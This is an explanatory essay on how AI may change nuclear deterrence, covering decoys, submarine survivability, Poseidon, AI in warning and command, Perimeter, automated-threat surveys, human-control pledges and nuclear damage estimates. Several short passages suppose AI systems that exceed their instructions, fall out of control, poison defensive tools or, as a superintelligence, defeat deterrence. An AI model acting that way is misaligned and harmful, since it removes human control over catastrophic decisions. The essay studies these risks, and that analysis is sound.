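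Recent wars suggest that deception still works under heavy surveillance, but attackers can use it too. In Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones hidden in lorries. *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready* (Singer, 2025) cites this as one of several cases that year in which armies tricked their opponents. The targets included part of Russia's retaliatory forces. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that satellite images showed seven destroyed Tu-95 bombers. Russia has since scattered its newer Tu-160 bombers among several bases, where the same researchers can still count them in satellite images.

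Deterrence depends on the attacker doubting that it can destroy every launcher, and deception does not always create that doubt. If an attacker believes its AI has found all 100 launchers when 30 of them are decoys, it may strike with confidence and then suffer retaliation. The decoys would have fooled the attacker without deterring it. It is safer for the attacker to be uncertain than to be wrongly confident, so a state may want its rivals to know that it has decoys but not which objects they are.

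The defender cannot test its decoys against a rival's secret software, so it too is unsure whether they would work. Geist and Blumenthal expect a "more jittery world" in which governments can no longer judge who has the advantage and suspect that even honest attempts at openness are staged. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* draws a more hopeful conclusion from Geist's work, that this uncertainty could allow nuclear deterrence to hold. Both could be true, since uncertainty may discourage a government from attacking and still leave it anxious.

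*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites James Johnson's *AI and the Bomb* (2023) for the view that advanced AI might in some respects make nuclear weapons more survivable, but also for the fear that it could find submarines and mobile launchers. It also cites Johnson for the point that AI could both strengthen a state's computer defences and help an opponent break through them. If both sides can use AI to find the same flaws, survivability depends partly on whether the defender finds and repairs them first.

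### Could countermeasures defeat a superintelligence?

Fearon's essay, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, considers the extreme case in which one state has an AI far more capable than any human. Fearon argues that even this state could not count on a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence.

The argument begins with limits that apply to any intelligence. No intelligence could break the laws of physics. Nor could it predict a coin toss in a private room, so it could not anticipate a military move that depended on such a toss. It also could not forecast the result of a complex process, such as a disarming strike, without information about the thousands of small events involved. AI might improve simulations of a strike, but without a rehearsal it would be very hard to tell whether their forecasts were better or badly misleading.

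Fearon then suggests countermeasures. A state that feared hacking could isolate its command systems from outside networks. If it feared better missile defences, it could use decoys, missiles that change course or weapons that do not travel by missile. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, they could move to lakes that an enemy's navy could not reach, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that the simplicity of nuclear weapons may protect them. The weapons are not on a network, and their missiles can run on technology familiar to engineers in the 1950s. Goldstein and Salib are less sure about the systems that transmit launch orders.

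An obvious objection is that people cannot list the inventions of something much cleverer than themselves. Rendall and colleagues compare the attempt to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. A gorilla that prepared for stronger arms and sharper teeth would have no defense against a rifle. This counts against Fearon's list of countermeasures, because each is meant for an attack Fearon has thought of. It counts less against the coin toss, which stays unpredictable to any attacker who lacks the necessary information. But that limit on prediction is much narrower than Fearon's conclusion, because an attacker that cannot predict where a launcher will go might still watch it arrive or stop its crew from firing. Fearon admits to having no answer if AI could brainwash the people who run a nuclear force.

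Fearon replies that useful discussion of policy becomes impossible if one may assume any power that physics allows. That is a good reason not to plan around unlimited AI, but it does not show that the danger is small. The argument about testing holds up better against the objection, although a leader who had seen an AI repeatedly succeed at unprecedented projects might come to trust it with an untested attack.

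A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* commented that an AI that could restore itself from backups might accept the destruction of 99% of its own side if it destroyed the enemy completely. Surviving submarines would not deter such an AI, however well they hid. The author replied that the same reasoning applies to states, since a government that cares less about its civilians is harder to deter, and that automation could reduce such a government's practical need to protect them.

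### Poseidon and autonomous delivery

Russia is already developing Poseidon, an autonomous nuclear-powered torpedo for a second strike. It is 24 metres long and would carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean to a coastal target. It became public in November 2015, when Russian television briefly showed a supposedly secret briefing slide. Most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate, according to Geist and Lohn. Geist and Lohn, like Fearon, link the project to Russian fears about American missile defences, which a torpedo avoids.

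Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, gives the torpedo's reported range as 10,000 km and its maximum depth as 1,000 metres. At 100 km/h, the rough speed that Geist and Lohn suggest, the longest journey would take just over four days. That is much too slow for a surprise attack but may be acceptable for retaliation. The torpedo needs autonomy on such a long journey because underwater communication is too difficult for anyone to steer it. It would have to navigate and avoid anti-submarine defences by itself. Russia could still leave the decision to launch to people, but if a crew cannot easily contact the torpedo, they cannot easily call it back.

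In Newsit's *Το πυρηνικό υποβρύχιο Khabarovsk έβγαλε στη θάλασσα ο Πούτιν* (2026), the former NATO official William Alberque thinks Russia could exploit the Poseidon's long journey by launching one early in a crisis, announcing that it is in the water, and threatening American submarine bases if the United States intervenes. Russia would then be using a retaliatory weapon for blackmail.

Poseidon does not appear to have entered service. Underwater trials began in December 2018, and Kristensen and colleagues list an apparently aborted test in November 2022. In October 2025, Putin announced that a Poseidon had been launched from a submarine and had started its reactor for the first time. RIA Novosti's *Путин рассказал о постановке аппарата "Посейдон" на боевое дежурство* (2026) reports that Putin said in July 2026 that Russia was still moving towards completing the work. Delivery is planned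 for 2027, but specialists cited in Lenta.ru's *Российский ядерный «Посейдон» подежурит где-то в океане* (2026) say only that the first torpedoes will go on duty by the end of the decade. The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon "nuclear super torpedo" goes to sea* (2026) finds no confirmation that a finished, deployable weapon exists.

The submarines are further along. The Russian navy has had the converted *Belgorod* since July 2022, and the purpose-built *Khabarovsk* began sea trials in August 2026. The *Khabarovsk* must pass more checks before it joins the fleet, according to El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* (2026). It can reportedly carry six torpedoes, while estimates for the *Belgorod* range from four to six.

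With so few submarines to carry it, Poseidon does little to help Russia's nuclear forces survive a first strike. Until launch, the torpedoes are only as safe as their submarines, and an attacker able to find a dozen missile submarines could probably find two more. Hiding torpedoes on the seabed in advance, a possibility Fearon mentions, would remove this dependence on submarines. Poseidon's main benefit is that it can get past missile defences. The Insider adds that Russia cannot test the complete weapon without risking an environmental disaster. Fearon's doubts about an untested first strike therefore apply to this form of retaliation too, although the retaliating state needs only a few weapons to work.

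Undersea autonomy may be more useful for deception. Kristensen and colleagues describe the Arktur, a possible Russian missile submarine for the late 2030s that might carry an uncrewed underwater vehicle. The head of its design bureau promises greater stealth and the ability to disorient enemy forces.

### Which states could adapt in time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that AI could automate military research and open large gaps between rivals before the weaker side could adjust. In the Cold War, new weapons arrived slowly enough for each side to respond to the other. If the United States had had fully developed intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. If AI opened a similar gap, deterrence would hold for a while because the leading state could not be sure that a first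 strike would succeed, but the other side would have to use that time to make its forces survivable again.

Whether a rival has enough time to respond depends on the countermeasure. If the leading state needs three years to build a system for tracking submarines and its rival notices after one, the rival has two years left. Decoys and new patrol patterns might be ready by then, but a new submarine would not be. Kristensen and colleagues find that Russia's Borei-class missile submarines have taken an average of eight years from the start of construction to delivery. At that pace, a submarine begun when the rival noticed would arrive six years after the tracking system was finished.

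The essay rates China's chances well above Russia's for this reason. China has fewer warheads, but its own AI industry could speed up its factories, design new weapons and help its leaders resist manipulation. Its rival would remain too uncertain to attack, and China would keep gaining time. This is plausible as long as China stays close behind. At the tenfold rate of progress that Pruet and colleagues imagined, a six-month lag would equal five years of ordinary research.

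Russia has far more warheads but, according to the essay, almost no ability to compete in AI. Unless a country such as China supplied it with computing power and models, its weapons and economy would become obsolete. Russian industry is already struggling. In May 2026, the Sarmat missile, which Russia planned to introduce in 2018, had its first known successful flight test in four years. Russia could respond faster by loading stored warheads onto its existing missiles and bombers. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that this could increase the deployed arsenal by up to 60%, although loading the submarines would take months and loading the land-based missiles would take several years. The extra warheads would let each surviving submarine do more damage but would not make it harder to find.

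The essay suggests that Russia might eventually collapse from economic pressure, as the Soviet Union did, though Soviet nuclear forces were still intact when the country fell apart. Goldstein and Salib expect that if nuclear deterrence held, a United States that had lost the AI race could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory.

Small nuclear states look most exposed, because they have fewer weapons of fewer kinds and often depend on a stronger neighbour for trade. Yet the same essay estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to stop a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile reliably. Fearon also points to North Korea, which has 7% of the United States' population and a minuscule economy but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons.

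Several countermeasures need little or no AI. A state can keep its weapons simple and off networks, choose their movements at random, build decoys and supplement encrypted radio with printed code tables. Without good recognition software, however, it could not easily check whether its decoys were convincing. It could ask an ally to check them, but the ally would then learn a great deal about the state's forces.

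A state that found these measures inadequate might turn to more dangerous ones. Goldstein and Salib mention giving more people the authority to launch, automating retaliation, or threatening to explode a hidden stockpile at home, which would risk a nuclear winter that harmed everyone. Fearon raises the possibility of hiding weapons inside a rival's territory before a war. All of these would increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised explosion. Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident nuclear states are in their second-strike capability, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed. If so, the states least able to hide their forces will be under the most pressure to automate retaliation.

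## How AI could keep command of a retaliatory strike working

A submarine that survives a first strike can retaliate only if someone with the authority to order a strike is still alive and can reach the submarine. An attacker that cannot find the submarine may therefore attack the leaders, the communications or the warning sensors. AI could help a state keep all three working, but nearly every use of it also creates a corresponding risk of failure.

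### From warning to launch

Sensors detect a possible attack, analysts assess whether it is real, and a leader decides how to respond. Officers authenticate the order by checking that it came from someone entitled to give it. A communications network transmits it, and crews launch the weapons.

| Step | How AI could help | Matching failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Recognise launches sooner in satellite and radar data | False warnings, or a missed attack |
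| Assess | Compare sensors and filter out false alarms | Operators trust the machine too much to question it |
| Decide | Summarise the situation and suggest options | Bad advice that nobody has time to trace to its source |
| Authenticate | Spot forged voices and messages | A forgery passes, or a genuine order fails the check |
| Transmit | Reroute messages around damage and detect intruders | The rerouting software becomes a target itself |
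| Launch | Find faults in weapons beforehand | A software error stops a launch or, if the software controls the weapon, causes one |

The known uses are still modest. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications or formal decision-making. According to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, called AI "integral" to its mission in March 2026 because it helps to analyse large streams of data. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who write on military AI, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear uses were a lower priority at the Pentagon than intelligence analysis, planning and office work. They also mentioned progress in using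 AI to defend nuclear networks against hackers.

Shanahan worries more about peripheral systems. The US Air Force alone owns over 100 systems for nuclear command, and many ordinary military networks feed information into them. If a program misreads a satellite picture, the error can enter an intelligence summary that may end up in a president's briefing. If information passes through five programs and each is independently right 99% of the time, all five are right only about 95% of the time. The president may not know that AI was involved. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

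### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported an incoming American attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided that the computer was wrong and reported a malfunction (Horowitz, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). The system showed only five missiles, far fewer than in a serious first strike. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently misled the satellites. If Petrov had passed the warning on, Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025, *Out of the Loop*), which would have been a first strike because no attack was under way.

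A modern AI system might have caught the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when a satellite warning system reported sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches. It could have checked the satellite signal against the angle of the sun, ground radar readings and the number of missiles in a plausible attack. It might also recognise a real launch sooner, which would give leaders more time to think. But there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks to learn from, so such a system would have to train mostly on simulations, and these would include sunlight on clouds only if their designers had thought of it.

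Better filtering also changes how people treat the alarms that remain. Suppose the chance of a real surprise attack is one in a thousand each year, and the system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm every five years. About 99.5% of its alarms are then false. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about 95% of alarms would still be false, but a false alarm would come only once in fifty years. An officer could serve a career without seeing one and might reasonably come to think the system infallible.

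Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment or other good evidence. Horowitz describes experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without an automated aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who had it did worse. They missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when their training and fully reliable indicators contradicted it. A future officer in Petrov's position might make the same errors.

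Too little trust is also dangerous. If officers ignore an AI system that correctly identifies an alarm as false, the state loses the benefit of having the system. Horowitz expects military users to go through a period of overconfidence, then one of excessive doubt, and finally to learn how far they can rely on the technology. This is plausible for drones or logistics software, which soldiers use every day. Operators of nuclear warning systems seem less likely to reach the last stage, because their experience consists of drills and false alarms.

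### AI as an adviser

Another scare in 1983 involved VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. As Schwartz and Horowitz recount, officials gave it selective information that mostly confirmed their existing fears. The resulting bias contributed to a Soviet decision to raise nuclear readiness during Able Archer, a NATO exercise. Petrov could doubt a satellite warning because he had other reasons to think it was wrong, but a leader has less reason to doubt an adviser who repeats the leader's own suspicions.

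Modern software could give leaders a much better picture of a crisis, including evidence that their staff had overlooked. It could also narrow their choices. Daryl Kimball warns in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that commanders under pressure may receive a computer-generated menu of responses that leaves out more creative ones. A leader who has six minutes to choose from a list of military options is unlikely to consider making a telephone call instead. An opponent could also try to influence the advice. Shanahan suggests that it might fabricate recordings of political or military leaders, or spread disinformation to distort the indicators that analysts watch for signs of war.

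### Why an attacker cannot safely test a cyberattack

Instead of deceiving the leaders, an attacker might try to stop their order from reaching the weapons. Keeping the network that carries the order off the internet doesn't fully protect it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, as proof that hackers can get into isolated systems.

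The attacker would have difficulty finding out beforehand whether the attack would work. A trial on the real network might alert the defender, who would repair the flaw and start looking for others. The defender might also mistake the trial for the start of a first strike. A trial on a replica is safer, but the attacker can copy only what it knows about. It may never have seen the emergency communications in use, and new equipment or software could remove the flaw before the attack. People may also have instructions to follow if they lose contact. For that situation, British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which hacking a network would not change.

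If an order can travel by four routes and an attacker has an independent 95% chance of blocking each one, the attacker blocks all four about 81% of the time, so the order gets through nearly one time in five. The attacker also cannot check whether 95% is the right figure. But the four routes may share a weakness. AI software that reroutes messages among all four would be such a weakness, so a state that adopts it should keep at least one route that works without it.

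The defender has the advantage of being able to test its own network as often as it likes and use AI to search for flaws. But the AI tools also need protection. An attacker that corrupted their training data, for instance, might train them to ignore its intrusion.

Uncertainty does not deter everyone. In 2023, Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer published a study of war games they had run with military officers, government officials and academics. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that could exploit such a weakness launched a nuclear attack. Even the lower figure would be alarming in a real crisis. But losing a war game does far less harm than losing a war, so the figures are better evidence of the temptation to attack than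 of how often governments would give in to it.

An intrusion might begin without an order. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. They worry about an autonomous system that malfunctions, exceeds its instructions or falls under someone else's control, and then interferes with a nuclear command network. The affected state might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had meant to attack. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start such an operation, and Jiang proposes a military hotline for incidents involving AI.

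### What a delay can do

A cyberattack that delays a launch order by half an hour can be as effective against missiles in silos as one that blocks the order permanently, because a missile is lost if its order arrives after the enemy warhead does.

Mobile launchers that survive the first attack have more time, but the attacker can keep hunting them. If 100 survive and the attacker destroys a tenth of those left every hour, about 28 remain after 12 hours and eight after a day. Meanwhile, the attacker could move its people into shelters, prepare its missile defences and offer terms to whoever is now in charge of the other country. A government that has lost its missile fields but still has most of its cities would have a strong reason to consider them.

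Submarines lose less by waiting than other nuclear forces do, because a submarine that is hidden in the morning is probably still hidden that night. A state that relies on them gains more from communications that can still deliver one short message a week after an attack than from software that saves two minutes before it. The state can also wait to find out whether there was an attack at all. Petrov's decision was so dangerous because Soviet leaders might have felt they had to act before any missiles landed.

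### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's solution was Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, a system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system first had to be switched on. It then monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was no link, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

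Experts disagree about the details of Perimeter and whether it was ever fully deployed. Horowitz says that in most accounts it first tried to contact the General Staff and passed authority to local commanders only if it got no response. Special rockets would then radio the launch order across the country. Perimeter therefore automated the transfer of authority and much of the communication, but still left the launch decision to a human.

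Perimeter would probably not have reacted to the 1983 alarm, because it was designed to detect explosions and there were none. Such a system could also make a false alarm less dangerous, because leaders who trust it to retaliate if they die have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

But the officer in the bunker would have been in a worse position than Petrov, who could consult other sources and telephone his superiors. The officer would know only that the sensors had registered an explosion and that nobody was answering. A nuclear accident that also cut the lines to Moscow could look the same as an attack. The human step is a safeguard only if that person can find out more and has some freedom to do nothing.

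### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the reasoning as being that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones (such as Russia's Poseidon) leave less time to respond to a first strike, and that an attack might disable American nuclear command before the president could give an order. On this reasoning, if retaliation were automatic, an attacker would gain nothing by striking quickly or by killing the president.

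The problem is real, but automating the launch means choosing between using the silo-based missiles before they are destroyed and avoiding a launch by mistake. A system that responds to warnings could launch those missiles in time, but it would be vulnerable to false alarms like the one in 1983. A system that waits until it detects nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, is much safer but would act too late to launch most of them. Most of the surviving missiles would be on submarines, which don't need to launch within minutes. Their crews need an order that will eventually arrive and a successor with the authority to give it, and both are possible without letting a machine decide whether to launch.

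Critics raise several other objections. Automated systems fail in ways their designers did not expect, and Schwartz and Horowitz point to the flight-control software behind the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Speed can turn a small error into a large one before anyone notices. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but nobody could undo a nuclear launch. Hackers could also try to set the system off, perhaps for a third party that wanted the two rivals to fight.

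Even people who are fairly optimistic about AI in nuclear forces mostly reject this use of it. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who argued in 2021 that AI could strengthen nuclear stability, insisted that accountable humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz adds the more practical objection that leaders usually want to control escalation and armed forces want weapons that work. He thinks full automation may in theory tempt a military that truly fears the sudden loss of its leaders, but that growing awareness of AI's flaws makes it unlikely.

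### Do automated threats frighten people?

A government might also want an automated system for attack. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, compared nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, only the other can prevent a crash by swerving. A machine that will launch even if its owner later wants to stop it could similarly pressure a rival government to back down.

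Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments, each describing a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Respondents first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there. They then read that Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the automated version, an AI system would launch by itself as soon as Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order.

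The first experiment, in September 2023, used 800 members of the British public, with about 400 reading each nuclear version. With an explicit nuclear threat of either kind, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. When a computer was in charge instead of Putin, respondents put the chance of nuclear use more than 12 percentage points higher and the risk of an accidental launch 13 points higher. The share strongly opposed to defying the threat was also higher, at 20% compared with 10.9%.

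Some of that difference may have come from a sentence stating outright that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed it for a second experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. The automated threat was still more believable. The difference in willingness to back down was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, 117 members of the British parliament read both nuclear versions of the scenario in random order. On average they put the chance of nuclear use at 39.1% under the automated threat and 38.5% under the human-controlled one, a difference too small to be evidence of an effect. They saw no significant difference in the risk of an accident either. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat than the human-controlled one, a difference of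 ten or eleven MPs. On the full seven-point scale, the difference was only 0.18 points.

Oddly, MPs who thought the machine no more likely to fire were still less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar system and so were more cautious. Or they may have thought it easier to justify to voters why they backed down if they could point to something as unprecedented as an automated launch system. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

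*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that, overall, automation made the threats more credible and respondents readier to back down. The results for MPs give some support to the finding about backing down, but the evidence on credibility comes from the two samples of the public, who would not be making the decision.

The hypothetical survey also left out what may be the hardest part of the strategy, convincing the other side that the response is really automated, because it told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the order. A real leader could announce an automated system and secretly keep an off switch, and the other side couldn't easily tell. The MPs answered individually in a few minutes, whereas a government would argue for hours with its generals and allies. Reading the two versions one after the other may have made the contrast seem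 more important than it would in a real crisis, when only one threat exists. All three experiments concern an invader's threat, so they provide little evidence on whether automated retaliation would deter a first strike.

The results also suggest that nuclear threats can harm the country making them. Explicit threats made the British public more supportive of a large increase in defence spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament, so Russia might get its way in Estonia but then face a better-armed NATO.

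### Which states would take the risk

Horowitz argues that states confident in their second strike take fewer risks with AI because they have less to gain from it. A state whose submarines will survive and receive its orders has little use for a fast but unreliable machine. A state that expects to lose its leaders or most of its weapons in the first hour may see automation as its best chance of retaliating. Horowitz thinks this may be why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, and why North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted.

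Russia fits this pattern less well because it has a large arsenal and more than one kind of retaliatory force, yet Soviet leaders built Perimeter, and Russia has pursued Poseidon and discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz attributes the recent projects to Russia's belief that its conventional forces are weaker than America's, which makes it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Perimeter suggests that a state can be confident its missiles will survive and still doubt that anyone will be left to order their use. Confidence in the chain of command probably matters more for automated retaliation than confidence in the weapons.

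The type of government may also matter. Horowitz expects autocrats to be more willing to automate, because they often distrust their own officers and a machine will not refuse an order. But an autocrat might equally distrust a machine that could launch without permission, or the engineers who built it.

If Horowitz's thesis is right, the states most tempted to automate also have the least reason to promise not to. The thesis is a prediction, though, because there is little evidence so far on how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems, as Horowitz acknowledges.

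### Promises of human control in late 2026

Horowitz names the United States, China, Britain and France as nuclear-armed states that have said they will keep AI out of key decisions on nuclear weapons. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not on the list.

The promises differ in scope. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That covers warning and advice as well as launch, although Shanahan notes that the paper never mentions AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower, non-binding agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. About 60 countries have endorsed a separate American-led declaration on military AI. Shanahan reports that its draft called for human control over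 nuclear use, but the final text does not mention nuclear weapons.

Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more than nuclear weapons but is vaguer, since "involved" could mean anything from making a decision to watching a screen.

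The Chinese account is more cautious. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, according to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* mentions only a pledge of closer cooperation on AI in the declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Putin that day.

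States without nuclear weapons have pressed for more. Resolution 80/23, which the UN General Assembly passed in December 2025, asks states to keep nuclear command entirely under human control, but no nuclear-armed state supported it, according to *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* on the Russian news site Pravda.Ru. A year later, 75 countries made a similar appeal at the first conference to review the treaty banning nuclear weapons, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

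This leaves open how much automation is too much. Perimeter left the final decision to an officer, so a state could rebuild it with modern AI and still claim to have a human in the loop. A state could make the same claim if its leader had three minutes to approve a software recommendation that nobody had time to question. Jiang wants the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they cannot use the term for different arrangements.

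Verification would be harder still. Satellites can be used to count silos, but not to check whether a command centre's software waits for a person to approve a launch. Inspectors who examined the software might learn how to attack it, and its owner could change it after they left. Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told WFTV that trust between the two countries was very low and that neither had much incentive to restrict itself if it doubted the other would do the same.

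Kimball proposes a formal commitment to human control, along with automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. He also wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would do the most to give a future Petrov time to investigate. Russia and the United States would then have to accept that they might lose most of their silo-based missiles before responding. They are more likely to accept this if they trust their submarines.

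## Why damage from nuclear weapons is hard to predict

A leader who plans a nuclear strike, or threatens one in retaliation, relies on estimates of what the weapons would do. Physicists can calculate the blast from a given bomb fairly well, but estimates of deaths from fallout vary by a factor of ten or more, and scientists still disagree about whether smoke from burning cities would cause famine on the other side of the world.

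### Blast and prompt radiation

The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of its yield, the energy it releases. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of 15 kilotons, equal to 15,000 tons of TNT. A 100-kiloton warhead is nearly seven times as powerful, but it knocks down buildings only about 1.9 times as far away. A 20% error in the yield therefore leads to an error of only about 6% in the distance. *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a meeting summary from Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists, warns that a single 100-kiloton explosion could devastate urban areas several kilometres away.

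Damage also depends on the height of the burst. An explosion in the air spreads moderate damage over a wider area than one at ground level, which concentrates it. But the number of deaths depends mostly on how many people live nearby, and so on the choice of targets. American missile silos are in thinly populated areas, while many bomber and submarine bases are close to cities. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report to the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, calculated that an attack on one air base near Sacramento would put more than 600,000 people at risk from the immediate effects.

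Prompt radiation is the burst of gamma rays and neutrons released in roughly the first minute after detonation. Air absorbs it strongly, so its lethal range grows slowly with yield. Around a large weapon, most people close enough to receive a fatal dose would die from the blast or burns anyway, so errors in the radiation estimate hardly change the estimated death toll. These errors matter more for small weapons, and they also matter if the analyst counts cancers that appear decades later. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Weapons Use in Northeast Asia*, from RECNA, a research centre at Nagasaki University, includes these cancers in its estimates.

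### Fire

The flash from a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away, although haze or a hill may block it. The blast wave that follows can blow out flames, but it can also start new fires and leave smouldering rubble that burns later. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, concludes that scientists do not understand well how the blast and the fires interact.

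With enough fuel and the right weather, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, a single fire whose rising column of hot air draws in wind from all sides. Whether this happens depends heavily on the fuel load, the amount of burnable material in a given area, which is poorly known for modern cities. The cities that burned in the Second World War may not be a reliable guide because building materials, street plans and fire safety have changed. It is also unknown how much firefighters could do if the explosion wrecked the roads and water mains.

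For one-megaton explosions in the air, a model in which fire spreads predicts 1.5 to 4 times as many deaths as a model based on blast pressure alone. It also predicts fewer injuries, because many people the blast would have injured die in the fire.

### Why the same attack gives different totals

If the fireball touches the ground, it vaporises soil and draws it up into the mushroom cloud. The soil mixes with radioactive material from the bomb, condenses into particles and comes down as fallout, sometimes hundreds of kilometres away. A burst high enough to keep the fireball off the ground creates very little fallout. Because silos are so hard, an explosion at ground level gives the best chance of destroying one with a single warhead, which means the most effective attack on silos also produces the most fallout.

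The amount of radioactive fallout depends on the weapon's yield and on how much of its energy comes from splitting atoms rather than fusing them. Wind determines where the particles go. Rain washes them out of the cloud, creating a patch of intense radiation where it falls and reducing the fallout elsewhere.

The number of deaths from fallout depends on shelter. A basement with earth piled against its walls and windows might cut the dose to a twentieth. In one of the Office of Technology Assessment's examples, someone outdoors for ten hours receives about 6 grays, which is almost certainly fatal, while someone in the basement receives 0.3. (A gray is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a dose of 4 grays kills about half of those who receive it.) If the fallout is ten times as intense, people in the same basement receive 3 grays in ten hours and may not survive. Seven hours after the explosion,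 the radiation has fallen to about a tenth of its level at one hour, and after two days to about a hundredth, so survival depends heavily on whether people reach shelter early and can stay there.

Governments have used these variables to reach very different casualty estimates for much the same attack. James Schlesinger, the US defence secretary, gave senators an estimate of about 800,000 civilian deaths if the Soviet Union fired a one-megaton warhead at each of 1,054 American silos (Drell and von Hippel, 1976). The estimate assumed that the public had extensive civil defences and used them. Schlesinger cited it as evidence that a limited nuclear attack need not cause massive civilian casualties. Some senators were sceptical, and a panel that included the physicist Sidney Drell challenged its assumptions.

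The Office of Technology Assessment compared several government studies of attacks on American silos and found estimates of 2 million to 20 million deaths within 30 days. It declined to pick a best estimate, but thought that totals below 8 to 10 million required quite optimistic assumptions. The top of the range was plausible only if the attack came without a prior crisis that gave people time to learn about shelter. For attacks that also hit bomber and submarine bases, the range was 2 million to 22 million. Attacking these extra targets would certainly kill more people, but the uncertainty about fallout is so large that the two ranges are nearly the same.

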